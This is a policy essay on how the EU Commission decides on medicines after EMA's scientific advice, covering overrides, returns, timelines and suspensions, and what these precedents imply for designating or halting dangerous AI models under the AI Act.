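The effect of METR's verdict on the automated-research argument depends on who has the burden of proof. The verdict would count against Anthropic if the company had to show that the risk was very low, but with the same verdict the model would stay in use if the authorities had to show a danger.

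## The Commission's binding decision and its departures from scientific advice

Only the European Commission can decide whether a medicine goes on the market after the CHMP has given its opinion, and it may disagree with that opinion, positive or negative. It can return the opinion to EMA for another look, or override it by adopting a final decision with the opposite outcome. The clearest example of an override is the refusal of a French drug for rare liver disorders, which ended badly for the Commission.

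### Why EMA advises and the Commission decides

EU law limits how much power the Commission can delegate. The rule goes back to a 1958 case that Meroni, an Italian steel company, brought against the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community. The High Authority had let outside bodies run a scheme of levies on scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive tasks that a court can check against set criteria, because bodies with wide discretion would make policy without bearing responsibility for it.

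Authorising a medicine requires this kind of discretion. A trial can show that a drug slows an illness slightly and causes brain bleeding in some patients, but someone must still judge whether the benefit justifies the risk. Under the Meroni doctrine, EMA can prepare that judgement in great detail while the Commission takes responsibility for it.

The Court has since relaxed the doctrine. In 2014 it accepted that the EU's securities regulator could itself ban short selling in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the ban. Lawmakers might therefore be able to give EMA some binding powers, but they have kept the old division. The Council of the European Union's compromise text of the pharmaceutical reform still describes the agency's main task as providing scientific opinions, so that EU institutions and member states can exercise their powers over medicines.

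A finding about a dangerous AI capability would mix measurement and judgement in the same way. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with help from Heron, the invented model from earlier sections. The count is a measurement, but whether 12 is too many depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Governments could set the limit in advance, so that scientists would only have to measure, or they could let somebody decide case by case. Meroni would not bind a body outside the EU, but governments elsewhere may be just as reluctant to let experts halt an industry on their own authority.

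### From draft decision to vote

After receiving an opinion, the Commission has 15 days to draft a decision, and the reform shortens this period to 12. The draft first goes through internal consultation, because every decision must reflect the position of the whole Commission (European Commission, 2005). If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation of the differences. The company and the member states receive the draft.

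The reform text expressly allows the Commission to return an opinion to EMA "in duly justified cases". The Commission may also refer an application back if a government raises important scientific or technical questions that the opinion did not address. Drafting and voting start again once EMA has replied.

The Standing Committee then votes on the draft by qualified majority. A draft passes if 55% of the countries (15 of the 27) support it and together have at least 65% of the EU's population, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee "no opinion" on lecanemab for the treatment of Alzheimer's* (2025). Rejecting a draft also takes a qualified majority. A country's population therefore matters in this committee, unlike in the CHMP, and populations range from almost a fifth of the EU's total in Germany to little more than a thousandth in Malta.

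Many combinations of votes reach neither the majority needed to approve a draft nor the majority needed to reject it. Suppose 20 governments, representing 60% of the population, support a draft and the other seven oppose it. The supporters have enough countries but represent too few people to approve the draft, and the opponents have too few countries to reject it. Officials call this result "no opinion". Abstentions make it more likely, because a government that abstains adds its country and its population to neither side.

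| Result of the vote | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority for the draft | Adopt it |
| Qualified majority against the draft | Revise it or take it to the appeal committee, but not adopt it |
| Neither ("no opinion") | Revise it or take it to the appeal committee |
| Neither, in the appeal committee as well | Decide for itself |

The appeal committee also consists of member state representatives and votes by the same rules. The preamble to the EU's law on committee procedure allows the Commission to act against a committee's opinion only in very exceptional circumstances and for a limited period.

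An appeal seldom produces a majority when the first vote did not. In 2018 the appeal committee considered 12 drafts, all in health and consumer policy, and gave no opinion on any of them, according to the parliamentary database Parltrack. The Commission still adopted 11 of them. According to a European Commission proposal, governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against a draft authorising a genetically modified organism, either in the first vote or on appeal.

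This arrangement can suit the governments, because a minister who abstains does not have to defend an unpopular product at home, and the Commission will probably approve it anyway. But the Commission, which wrote the draft, then also makes the final decision, and the vote has done little except delay it.

### Orphacol, the override that a court annulled

Laboratoires CTRS, a French company, developed Orphacol to treat two liver disorders that can kill babies who are not treated properly in their first weeks or months. It applied for EU authorisation in October 2009. The CHMP gave a positive opinion on 16 December 2010 and, after the Commission asked for clarifications, a second positive opinion on 14 April 2011. The Commission nevertheless drafted a refusal.

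The member states voted against the draft refusal in the Standing Committee on 13 October 2011, as the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2012) records, and again in the appeal committee on 8 November. In December the health commissioner told CTRS that the Commission could not grant the authorisation because the legal conditions had not been met, and could not formally refuse it because of the appeal committee's vote.

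CTRS sued in January 2012, and the Czech Republic, France and the United Kingdom joined the case on its side. On 23 April, the day before the hearing, the Commission told the court that it would put a new draft refusal to the Standing Committee. This time the committee reached no majority either way. On 22 May the court told the parties when it would deliver its judgment, and three days later the Commission adopted the refusal.

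That made the lawsuit pointless, since CTRS had been challenging an earlier letter and the absence of a decision. The court did not rule on whether the Commission was right about the medicine, but ordered it to pay the company's costs, citing the exceptional circumstances. CTRS sued again within a week.

In the second case, which concerned the medicine Orphacol, the Commission raised two legal objections. A company normally has to submit trial results, but it can rely on published literature instead if doctors in the EU have used the substance for at least ten years, with recognised efficacy and acceptable safety. French hospitals had given patients cholic acid, Orphacol's active substance, between 1993 and 2007. The Commission argued that this did not count as the "well-established use" the rule requires. It also argued that a company relying on such use could not cite exceptional circumstances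 to excuse gaps in its data.

The court rejected both arguments and annulled the refusal on 4 July 2013. According to its press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing to grant a marketing authorisation for Orphacol* (EU General Court, 2013), doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients with the disorders when CTRS applied. The CHMP had concluded that a controlled trial would be unethical because it would expose patients to serious liver damage or death, and the Commission had not challenged this.

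CTRS received its authorisation in September 2013, according to the barristers' chambers Brick Court Chambers (2015). That was 33 months after the first positive opinion. Patients in France could already get the capsules under a national authorisation, so the delay probably mattered most elsewhere in Europe.

Asklepion Pharmaceuticals, an American company with its own commercial interest in cholic acid, asked to join the first case on the Commission's side, but the court turned it down. García Molyneux (2013) writes in *Orphacol* that the Commission had recognised cholic acid as an orphan medicine for a second time in 2009, and that the holder of this designation in effect represents Asklepion. According to Pink Sheet, the Commission had to defend its refusal against claims of "favouritism". The timing doesn't prove anything about the Commission's motives, but it helps explain why a company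 might suspect them when officials reject the advice of both the scientists and the governments.

The member states were voting on a draft refusal, so a large majority against it left CTRS without a decision. Anyone who wants an international body to vote on an AI trigger would have to say what happens to the model if the proposal fails. For example, if governments reject a draft finding that Heron is safe, its developer should not be free to carry on for another year while officials write a new draft.

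### The grounds for departing from advice

Neither the 2005 guide nor the reform text lists acceptable reasons for an override. The law requires the Commission to explain in detail any differences between its decision and the scientific opinion. In practice, this makes it hard to reject a scientific conclusion with a general remark about caution. If the CHMP has explained over many pages why a trial is convincing, anyone can compare its reasoning with the Commission's.

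The Orphacol case suggests that the Commission is best placed to disagree with the CHMP on legal questions. Its lawyers can judge whether an application meets the legal conditions, but it has no team of assessors to repeat the CHMP's work. In Orphacol, the Commission disagreed on the law and did not challenge the committee's view on the ethics of a trial. It still lost in court, because judges are at least as well qualified as its lawyers to interpret the law.

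Courts are more cautious about overruling scientific assessments. In December 2019 the General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to authorise a schizophrenia medicine and confirmed that the Commission and EMA have broad discretion, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EU General Court Backs European Commission in Refusal to Approve Schizophrenia Medicine* (2019). Companies therefore have a better chance if they challenge a decision on legal or procedural grounds, as the makers of Aplidin and Hopveus did over experts' possible conflicts of interest.

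The EU courts can annul a Commission decision even when it follows the committee's advice. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal of Hopveus, even though the refusal matched the CHMP's advice. In 2015 CTRS persuaded the General Court to annul another company's authorisation. Brick Court Chambers reports that statements in the rival medicine's product information and assessment report could have encouraged doctors to prescribe it outside its approved use, which would have undermined Orphacol's ten years of market exclusivity.

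Returns also have limits. García Molyneux cites a 2013 judgment about genetically modified organisms, in which the General Court warned that the Commission could not keep requesting opinions from the EU's food safety authority "in a dilatory manner" while it waited for new data. That case followed a different procedure, so the warning does not apply directly to medicines. It is still relevant, because an official who dislikes an opinion and cannot easily justify overriding it may be tempted to ask another question instead.

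This temptation would be stronger in an AI procedure, because there is always a newer test to ask about. Allowing only one return, restricted to specific questions and a fixed period, would leave room for real corrections.

### Lecanemab, returned and then authorised

The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which Eisai sells as Leqembi, shows what a justified return might look like. The CHMP initially recommended refusing it on 25 July 2024. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024), the main trial followed 1,795 people for 18 months and scored their symptoms on an 18-point scale. Patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on average and those on placebo by 1.66. The committee thought the 0.45-point difference was too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

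Eisai requested a re-examination and proposed a narrower use. The risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, so the company excluded them, which removed 274 patients from the analysis. Among the remaining patients, 8.9% of those on the drug had fluid build-up in the brain, compared with 1.3% of those on placebo. In the whole trial, 12.6% of patients on the drug had it. The benefit was about the same as before. On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended authorisation for this narrower group, with brain scans before and during treatment.

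The committee was divided. Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patients' associations, writes that it adopted the November opinion by majority.

The Commission usually simply approves such recommendations, according to Moran (2025) in *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator*, but in this case it asked the CHMP to consider safety information that had become available since November and to check whether the wording of the safety measures was clear enough. In February 2025 the committee replied, this time by consensus, that its opinion did not need updating.

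Governments still reached no qualified majority in the Standing Committee on 21 March. The appeal committee then voted separately on two draft decisions, both based on the same opinion, and gave no opinion on either, as ADI's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) reports. The Commission was free to decide and authorised the drug on 15 April, according to ADI's *European Commission approves first disease-modifying treatment for Alzheimer's disease in the EU* (2025).

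Experts from national regulators reached a consensus in February, but their governments could not agree in March. The experts had answered a narrower question. A member who voted against lecanemab in November could accept that the new safety information changed nothing and still think the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. Governments may also have been thinking about the cost of infusions and repeated scans, although the vote was not about payment. The Commission's summary, as ADI quotes it, gives the outcome of the votes but not how any country voted, whereas CHMP members who dissent must do so by name.

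The two cases differ in almost every respect after the positive opinion:

| | Orphacol | Lecanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Reply after the Commission's questions | Positive again | Positive again |
| Commission's draft decision | Refuse | Authorise |
| Standing Committee | Against the first draft, no opinion on the second | No opinion |
| Appeal committee | Against the first draft | No opinion on either draft |
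| Final decision | Refusal, annulled by the General Court | Authorisation |
| Type of departure | Return, then override | Return |
| Time from first positive opinion to authorisation | 33 months | 5 months |

The Commission's return of the opinion on lecanemab delayed patients' access to the drug and did not change the opinion. The Commission still had reason to return it, because it had new safety information and was about to let doctors prescribe a drug with a known risk of brain bleeding. Alzheimer Europe and other patients' groups objected to the delay because some people's disease would progress too far for treatment while they waited.

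In 2025 the Commission declined to renew the authorisation of ataluren, a muscular dystrophy drug, after later trials had failed to support it. Unlike the two earlier cases, this decision took a medicine away from people who were already using it, so it is the closer precedent for halting an AI model in use.

### How rare overrides are, and why

No official count of overrides since 1995 is readily available. EMA's running totals cover only the CHMP's opinions. The committee adopted 804 first opinions between January 2018 and June 2026, so even ten overrides in that period would be little more than 1%. Moran's "as usual" suggests that the true share is much lower.

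Some possible disagreements between the Commission and the committee never surface because companies withdraw their applications before the Commission has to decide. PharmaMar, for example, withdrew Aplidin during its second re-examination. Under the reform text, a company will no longer be able to withdraw its application after the committee has given an opinion, so more negative opinions should reach the Commission, which will have to formally adopt or reject them.

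A low number of overrides could mean that the CHMP's science is good. It could also mean that the Commission defers to the CHMP because it lacks the staff to find mistakes, in which case it would accept bad opinions as readily as good ones. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Some medicines that the CHMP recommended for early approval later turned out not to work, and the Commission had authorised them too.

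A less comfortable possibility is that the Commission influences the committee's opinion before it is written. If EMA's staff know what the Commission wants, the committee might shape its advice to match, and the Commission would never need to override it.

The two returns offer a little evidence against this. In both cases the Commission signalled its doubts and the CHMP kept its opinion, even though the Commission was preparing to refuse authorisation for Orphacol. But both cases are known because the disagreement became public, so they provide little evidence about cases where pressure worked.

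Hackers broke into EMA in late 2020 and leaked emails from its review of the first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. The emails give a rare look at the stage before the Commission's decision. In one from November, an EMA official described a tense call with the Commission and worried about how the Commission would react if Europe fell weeks behind other regulators. At the time, EMA's assessors still had serious questions about the quality of the vaccine's commercial batches. EMA said that the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, so individual messages may be unreliable.

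EMA recommended the vaccine on 21 December 2020, and the Commission authorised it the same day. The emails suggest that the Commission pressed the agency about the date. They do not show that it pressed for a particular answer, or that the assessors dropped an objection they still held. But a deadline can affect the answer by leaving assessors less time to pursue doubts. The official record shows an ordinary case of full agreement between the committee and the Commission.

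Outsiders also press the Commission directly once the opinion is out. On 3 April 2025, four days before the appeal committee met on lecanemab, Alzheimer Europe wrote to the health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, to express its "grave concerns" about the delay. It later argued that a refusal would send the wrong signal about Europe's openness to innovation. This argument about industrial policy would have been out of place in the CHMP. One advantage of a separate political decision is that people can raise such arguments after the scientists have finished.

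### Assessor and decider in one institution

The AI Act does not separate the two roles. The AI Office, which evaluates general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, which designates them. The scientific panel comes closest to being a separate adviser, but the Commission does not have to consult it.

| | New medicine | Designation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Main technical assessment | National teams and the CHMP | AI Office |
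| Outside opinion before the decision | Required | Optional |
| Role of member states | They vote on the draft | The Act provides for no vote |
| Explanation for departing from advice | Required, in detail | No specific duty |

Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's published version of 27 July 2026, gives the Commission the power of designation and mentions neither a vote nor a duty to consult governments. After an alert, governments are involved only through the AI Board. Under the Commission's text of Article 90, the AI Office must inform the Board before acting. The Board can comment, but the Article gives it no power to stop the Office.

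Governments have more influence over the general rules. The Commission can amend the criteria for designation by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Council or the European Parliament can block. A majority of governments could therefore block a change that made many more models eligible, but they have no vote on whether a particular model is designated.

Deciding without a vote has advantages. Designations cannot get stuck between two committees as lecanemab did. A government that wants to protect its national AI champion cannot assemble a blocking minority, though it can still lobby the commissioner. The medicines record also suggests that a vote would seldom change the result, since the Commission usually goes ahead when a committee delivers "no opinion".

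Merging the assessment with the decision is harder to defend. In the Orphacol case, anyone could see that the CHMP had recommended authorisation and the Commission had refused. If the committee had been a unit inside the Commission, its view might have stayed in an internal memo, and CTRS would have had a much weaker case. The same could happen at the AI Office. Article 52 would not require anyone to publish the evaluators' conclusion if they found that Wren, the invented model just below the computing threshold, was as capable as the leading models, but their superiors preferred not to designate it.

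An override of this sort would be invisible, so it would never be counted. The statistics might therefore look even better than those for medicines.

The Commission's duty to give reasons only partly fills the gap. EU treaties require reasons for legal acts, so a designation must include reasons, which the provider can challenge in court. A decision not to designate a model may not produce a legal act. The current rules on alerts do not even require the AI Office to explain why it has closed one. A provider has no reason to sue when its model is not designated, and rivals or members of the public would probably struggle to show that they had the right to sue.

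In medicines, the applicant wants a decision and will fight for one. CTRS spent almost 18 months in court before it won the annulment of the Orphacol refusal. Nobody in the AI procedure has both the motive and the means to fight like that for a finding of danger. The Commission could partly compensate, without a change in the law, by publishing the AI Office's technical assessment separately before it decides, with trade secrets removed.

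### Trade and political pressure on AI enforcement

The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, and most of the leading general-purpose models come from the United States. Because each decision must reflect the position of the whole Commission, a designation can become tied to trade talks about cars or steel. Refusing a medicine can also annoy a trading partner, but the Commission can cite the CHMP's published opinion in support.

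American officials have openly objected to European technology rules. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI and criticised the EU's digital laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

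Some of the pressure came from within Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and providers' duties began on schedule the following month. In November 2025, however, it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, saying that companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. The standards were in fact late, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed.

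Enforcement in 2026 has not obviously spared American companies. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October is some evidence that the Commission will act against large American developers when an incident is serious and public. It is weaker evidence about designations, where the Commission would have to act on its own reading of a model's capabilities, with no incident to justify it.

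A committee like the CHMP would make it harder for the Commission to give in to the pressure, though the pressure would remain. If independent experts had already published a finding that an American model was dangerous, the Commission would have to explain to Europeans why it disagreed. At present it can decline to designate a model without saying anything.

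## How long a determination takes, in ordinary and urgent cases

A company that applies to EMA with a new medicine usually waits about thirteen months for the Commission's decision. Experts spend roughly half of that time assessing the evidence, and the company spends almost a third of it answering their questions. The remaining time is for translations, legal checks and a vote by member states' governments.

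### The ordinary timetable

EMA allows its experts up to 210 "active" days for an assessment. The count stops while the company prepares its answers, usually for three months the first time and one month the second. If a month has 30 days and the decision takes the full 67 days after the opinion, the whole procedure lasts about 397 days:

| Stage | Days | Who is mainly at work |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment up to the first list of questions | 120 | National teams and the CHMP |
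| First clock-stop | 90 | The company |
| Assessment of the answers | 60 | National teams and the CHMP |
| Second clock-stop | 30 | The company |
| Final assessment and opinion | 30 | National teams and the CHMP |
| From opinion to binding decision | 67 | EMA, the Commission and the member states |
| Total | 397 | |

By this count, the authorities take 277 days and the company takes 120. The company must also supply translations during the last 67 days.

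Measured times are close to the calculation. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe (2023) put the average at 400 days. *Every Day Counts* (Jansen, Steele and Amesz, 2021) cites a median of 408 days for cancer medicines. Its timeline also includes about two weeks before the clock starts, when EMA checks that the application is complete. The ordinary procedure would therefore take around 410 days from submission.

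Neither measured figure separates the authorities' time from the company's. An average of 400 days could come from fast authorities and slow companies or the reverse, and a government that wanted to speed up determinations would need to know which.

Regulators can miss legal time limits. In January 2024 the UK's medicines regulator took an average of 333 days to decide national applications, against a limit of 210, according to *Medicine approval times in Europe to be cut by almost 15%* in The Pharmaceutical Journal. Even when it relied on an existing EU approval, it took 195 days instead of 67. The regulator said in December 2024 that it had cleared its backlog. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff and could also fall behind if several disputed cases arrived at once.

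Delay benefits the developer in a case against an AI model already in use, so the assessors would need the power to set a deadline for answers and then decide on whatever evidence they had.

### From opinion to decision

*Every Day Counts* examines the last 67 days in detail. The EFPIA Oncology Platform, a group of 19 drug companies, initiated and paid for the study. These companies have an interest in shortening that period because they can start selling a medicine sooner if the Commission decides sooner. The study's timings come from Commission data, so they are more reliable than its estimates of the delay's effects.

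Translating the product information takes 27 days after the CHMP adopts its opinion. The company has five days to supply it in all the EU's official languages, plus Icelandic and Norwegian. National reviewers then check the translations for 14 days, the company corrects them within six, and EMA checks the result in two.

The path to the legal decision partly overlaps with the translations:

- EMA sends the opinion to the Commission within 15 days
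- the Commission circulates a draft decision within another 15
- governments have 22 days to comment and vote in writing
- the Commission adopts the decision within a final 15

A government that says nothing during the 22 days counts as agreeing, so a busy ministry cannot hold up a medicine by accident.

Jansen and colleagues studied the 57 cancer medicines that the CHMP assessed between 2016 and 2020 and the Commission authorised. For the 56 with timings, the median time from CHMP opinion to Commission decision was 60 days and the mean was 64, with a range of 33 to 198 days.

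The slowest group of medicines took 132 days on average, and 107 of those days passed before the Commission had a draft decision. Possible causes include legal review, patent disputes, new safety concerns and a shortage of staff. Once the governments had voted, the Commission took an average of six days to adopt the decision for both the fastest and the slowest medicines.

The long delays thus arose mostly between the opinion and the decision, the part of the procedure that outsiders know least about. No public record shows how far a particular medicine has got in that period, so a company or a patients' group can see that a case is late but not who is holding it up.

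The study proposes three changes: running the translations and the decision in parallel (12 days saved), using more digital tools for translation (10 days), and shortening the vote when governments foresee no objection (15 days). Together they would remove 37 of the 67 days.

It also attributes 18,600 lost years of life to this phase for 11 recent cancer treatments, about 280 years for each day. The estimate assumes that the treatments work as well in ordinary use as their trials suggested. The study says the true loss across all cancer medicines is far greater, but this is doubtful for the many medicines that have never been shown to prolong life. National decisions on whether to pay for a cancer medicine take much longer than the Commission's decision, 561 days on average.

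The strongest argument for shortening the phase is that it hardly ever changes the outcome. Jansen and colleagues found that between 2011 and 2020 the opinion, draft decision, vote and final decision agreed in every case. They counted only new molecular entities, which may explain why their list omits the Commission's refusal of Orphacol in 2012.

The interval between the CHMP's opinion and the Commission's decision can still be useful. In 2014 the CHMP gave a positive opinion on Vynfinit, Neocepri and Folcepri, three products for use together in cancer patients. The authorisation was to be conditional on further results from a trial that was still running, but the trial ended early, which removed the basis for the authorisation. The company withdrew, and the Commission decided against authorisation. Had the Commission authorised the products on the day of the opinion, it would have had to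 take them off the market.

### What the new law changes

The Commission proposed in 2023 to cut the scientific assessment from 210 days to 180 and the decision phase from 67 to 46. *EU Reaches Pharma Package Deal*, a summary by the law firm ALTIUS, reports that the negotiated agreement keeps both figures.

The final compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), gives 12 days each to three of the four steps after the opinion. If the total is to be 46, that leaves only 10 days for the governments' vote:

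| Step | Present law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 210 | 180 |
| Clock-stops, if their length stays the same | 120 | 120 |
| EMA sends the opinion | 15 | 12 |
| Commission drafts a decision | 15 | 12 |
| Governments vote | 22 | 10 |
| Commission adopts the decision | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 397 | 346 |

The saving is 51 days, or 13%. All of it comes from the authorities' time, so the company's share of the total rises slightly.

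The 180 days, like the 210 they replace, count only active days. Under the compromise text, the count still stops whenever the committee asks the company for more information or gives it time to prepare an explanation. ALTIUS describes the 180 days as running "without a clock stop", which could be misread as an end to these pauses.

Most votes are routine, but cutting the voting period from 22 days to 10 would give a health ministry with doubts about a medicine less than half the present time to consult its experts and find allies. The compromise text asks the Standing Committee to adapt its rules so that medicines reach patients quickly, but it does not set the length of the vote.

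The reform also lets the CHMP end an assessment early. If the committee finds within the first 90 days that the data are too poor or too immature to assess, it must list the deficiencies in writing. EMA then gives the company a deadline to fix them. If the company misses the deadline, the application counts as withdrawn. This saves the experts' time for better applications and spares companies a year's wait for a foreseeable refusal.

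A company that contests an opinion will have 12 days to say so, instead of 15. It has 60 days from receiving the opinion to set out its grounds, and the committee then has another 60 days to reconsider. A re-examination can therefore add about 120 days, which would raise the new total from 346 days to 466.

EMA is relying on having fewer committees to make the shorter assessment possible. EPTRI still sees a challenge in keeping permanent paediatric expertise inside the agency, and searching for a specialist during a case could use up some of the days saved. Nobody will know whether the shorter assessment is achievable until the new time limits apply in December 2028.

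### Faster routes for urgent medicines

A company can ask for accelerated assessment if its medicine is of major interest for public health, for example because patients have no other treatment. If the CHMP agrees, the limit falls to 150 active days. The new law keeps this figure while shortening the ordinary limit, so accelerated assessment will save 30 days instead of 60.

In 2025 EMA made recommendations on 56 medicines for PRIME, its support scheme for promising medicines still in development, and accepted only 16.

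Urgency shortens the later stages only modestly. Four of the cancer medicines in the industry study had accelerated assessment, and their median time from opinion to decision was 50 days, compared with 60 for the whole group. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that officials do not automatically decide faster when the scientific assessment has been accelerated.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, EMA used a more radical method called rolling review. Ordinarily, the company submits everything at once, after its trials have finished. In a rolling review, it sends each set of results as soon as they are ready, and the assessors start reading while the trials continue.

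EMA began its rolling review of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in early October 2020, and the companies applied formally at the start of December. The formal procedure lasted about three weeks, until the authorisation on 21 December, but the assessors had been working for about eleven weeks by then. The Commission could decide on the same day as EMA's opinion because it did not wait for the translations, which normally come first.

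Most of the time saved came from starting early. The experts still had to read the same kinds of evidence, and they returned to the file several times as new data arrived. This takes more staff per medicine, so EMA could not do it for every application.

The new law makes a version of this permanent. EMA may offer a "phased review" for medicines that address an unmet need and are of major public interest, for certain antibiotics, and for medicines against a public health emergency. The company must submit complete packages of data, such as all the laboratory data, and EMA can suspend or cancel the review if the data prove immature.

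The AI Act's early notifications would allow a similar head start. During the months a model is in training, assessors could choose their tests and try them on earlier versions of it, though the Act does not require them to.

### Stopping a medicine already in use

Suspensions and withdrawals of medicines are a better guide to the speed of an AI halt than authorisations are, because people may be harmed while the authorities deliberate.

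In an urgent safety review under EU medicines law, EMA's safety committee has 60 days to make a recommendation, and the CHMP then has 30 days to adopt an opinion. The Commission can impose temporary measures during the review. A member state can also suspend a medicine on its own territory if urgent action is essential to protect health, but it must tell EMA and the Commission by the next working day.

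In March 2021, national governments acted faster than the EU's central bodies. Doctors had reported unusual blood clots in a few people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. EMA's safety committee concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, though it could not rule out a link to the rare clots. Several countries resumed vaccination the next day.

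The committee concluded on 7 April that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. It had taken a week to reach a provisional answer and almost four weeks to reach a fuller one. Both were much faster than an ordinary assessment, partly because the question was narrow. The committee only had to decide whether a particular kind of clot changed the vaccine's balance of benefits and risks, not reassess the whole vaccine.

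Because countries suspended the vaccine before investigating, people missed vaccinations during a deadly wave of the pandemic, and some of them may have become permanently wary of the vaccine. European countries then adopted different policies. Some limited the vaccine to older people, with different age limits, and Denmark never resumed using it. The centralised procedure exists to avoid such differences, but it could not prevent them once each government had to decide how much risk to accept in its own vaccination campaign.

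The liver medicine Ocaliva shows how slow a contested withdrawal can be. It had a conditional authorisation, and the trial meant to confirm its benefit failed to do so. EMA began a review in October 2023. The CHMP recommended revoking the authorisation in June 2024 and confirmed this in July, after the company asked for a re-examination. The Commission revoked the authorisation at the end of August.

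Within days, the President of the EU's General Court suspended the revocation while he considered the company's request for interim relief. He rejected the request in late November, and the revocation took effect again. The process took about 13 months from the start of the review, as long as an ordinary authorisation, and the court's temporary order accounted for almost three of those months.

The two cases differ in urgency. Regulators feared that the AstraZeneca vaccine might be killing people, whereas the main complaint about Ocaliva was that nobody had shown it to work. A dangerous AI capability would presumably be closer to the vaccine case. But a developer with billions at stake would probably fight as the maker of Ocaliva did, so a halt could start quickly, as with the vaccine, and then be disputed for a long time.

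The outcome in court would depend heavily on interim relief. EU judges rarely suspend a decision to prevent purely financial losses, because money can compensate for them later. ByteDance had to comply with its gatekeeper duties while it sued. An AI developer might argue that losing its lead over competitors is different, because no court can restore that lead a year later. The argument has some merit, and a judge might accept it long enough to keep a model in use for months.

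### Time limits in the AI Act

The AI Act gives providers and the AI Office a few short deadlines but sets none for the decisions that matter most:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider notifies a model that meets the condition | 2 weeks |
| Commission rules on the provider's objections | None |
| AI Office decides whether to act on a complete alert | 2 weeks |
| Commission evaluates a model | None |
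| Commission designates a model below the threshold | None |
| Commission asks for a restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |

The Commission could in principle designate a model within days. It could also leave the case undecided for years without breaching any time limit in the Act. The provider, unlike the maker of Orphacol, would have no reason to challenge the delay in court.

Article 93 is the Act's closest equivalent to a halt, allowing the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

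The dialogue is optional, which helps in an emergency. But the Article sets no end date for it, so a provider that keeps offering slightly better commitments might gain a lot of time. The Article also has no specific provision for temporary restrictions while an evaluation is running. Medicines law expressly covers this situation. The AstraZeneca case shows that authorities may have good reason to stop something for two weeks long before they can justify stopping it permanently.

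A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. As Stan reported in August 2026, the Commission's new powers let it evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. If the Commission evaluates a model early enough, it may not need to restrict access. Keeping a model off the market for another month is much less disruptive than removing it from thousands of products that other firms have built on it.

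A recall is also less effective for some AI models than for medicines. When a medicine loses its authorisation, pharmacies stop supplying it and patients soon run out. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can likewise switch it off. But if the provider has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. A finding made after such a release may therefore come too late, whatever the law allows.

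### How far AI moves in 397 days

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models would improve by the following amounts during procedures of different lengths:

| Procedure | Days | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary authorisation, present law | 397 | 15.2 |
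| Ordinary authorisation, new law | 346 | 13.3 |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from the start of the rolling review | about 76 | 2.9 |
| AI Office's response to an alert | 14 | 0.5 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, from Denmark's suspension to EMA's first conclusion | 7 | 0.3 |

The new pharmaceutical law would save about two points, and starting the assessment before the product is finished, as in the rolling review, would save about twelve. The index measures general capability, so a gain of 15 points does not measure how much better models have become at a particular dangerous task. Progress on that task could be faster or slower.

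Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 the best models anyone can download trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. If assessors opened a case on the best closed model on 4 January 2027 and followed the medicines timetable, they would reach a decision on 5 February 2028. If the gap stayed the same, a downloadable model of similar overall ability would have appeared around the beginning of April 2027, ten months before the decision.

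By then, halting the first model would mainly punish its developer, because users who wanted the dangerous capability could get it elsewhere and nobody could recall the copies. The three-month gap is an average over many skills at one moment. It may be wider for the skill in question, particularly if developers of open models remove dangerous material from their training data, but even a nine-month gap would close before the 397 days were over.

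However, much of the medicines timetable has no counterpart in AI. Assessors would not need 27 days to translate a package leaflet, and they could often settle a disputed result by rerunning the test. The separate assessments, the peer review and the company's reply are harder to shorten, and they give the medicines opinion its value.

How much delay is tolerable also depends on what the assessors find. If they establish in January that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, that will still be true in December. A finding that the model cannot is less durable, because users may discover better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Thirteen months is a long time to wait for a warning, but the delay may be even worse for an all-clear, which could be out of date by the time it is published.

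## Designing a layered determination for AI capabilities

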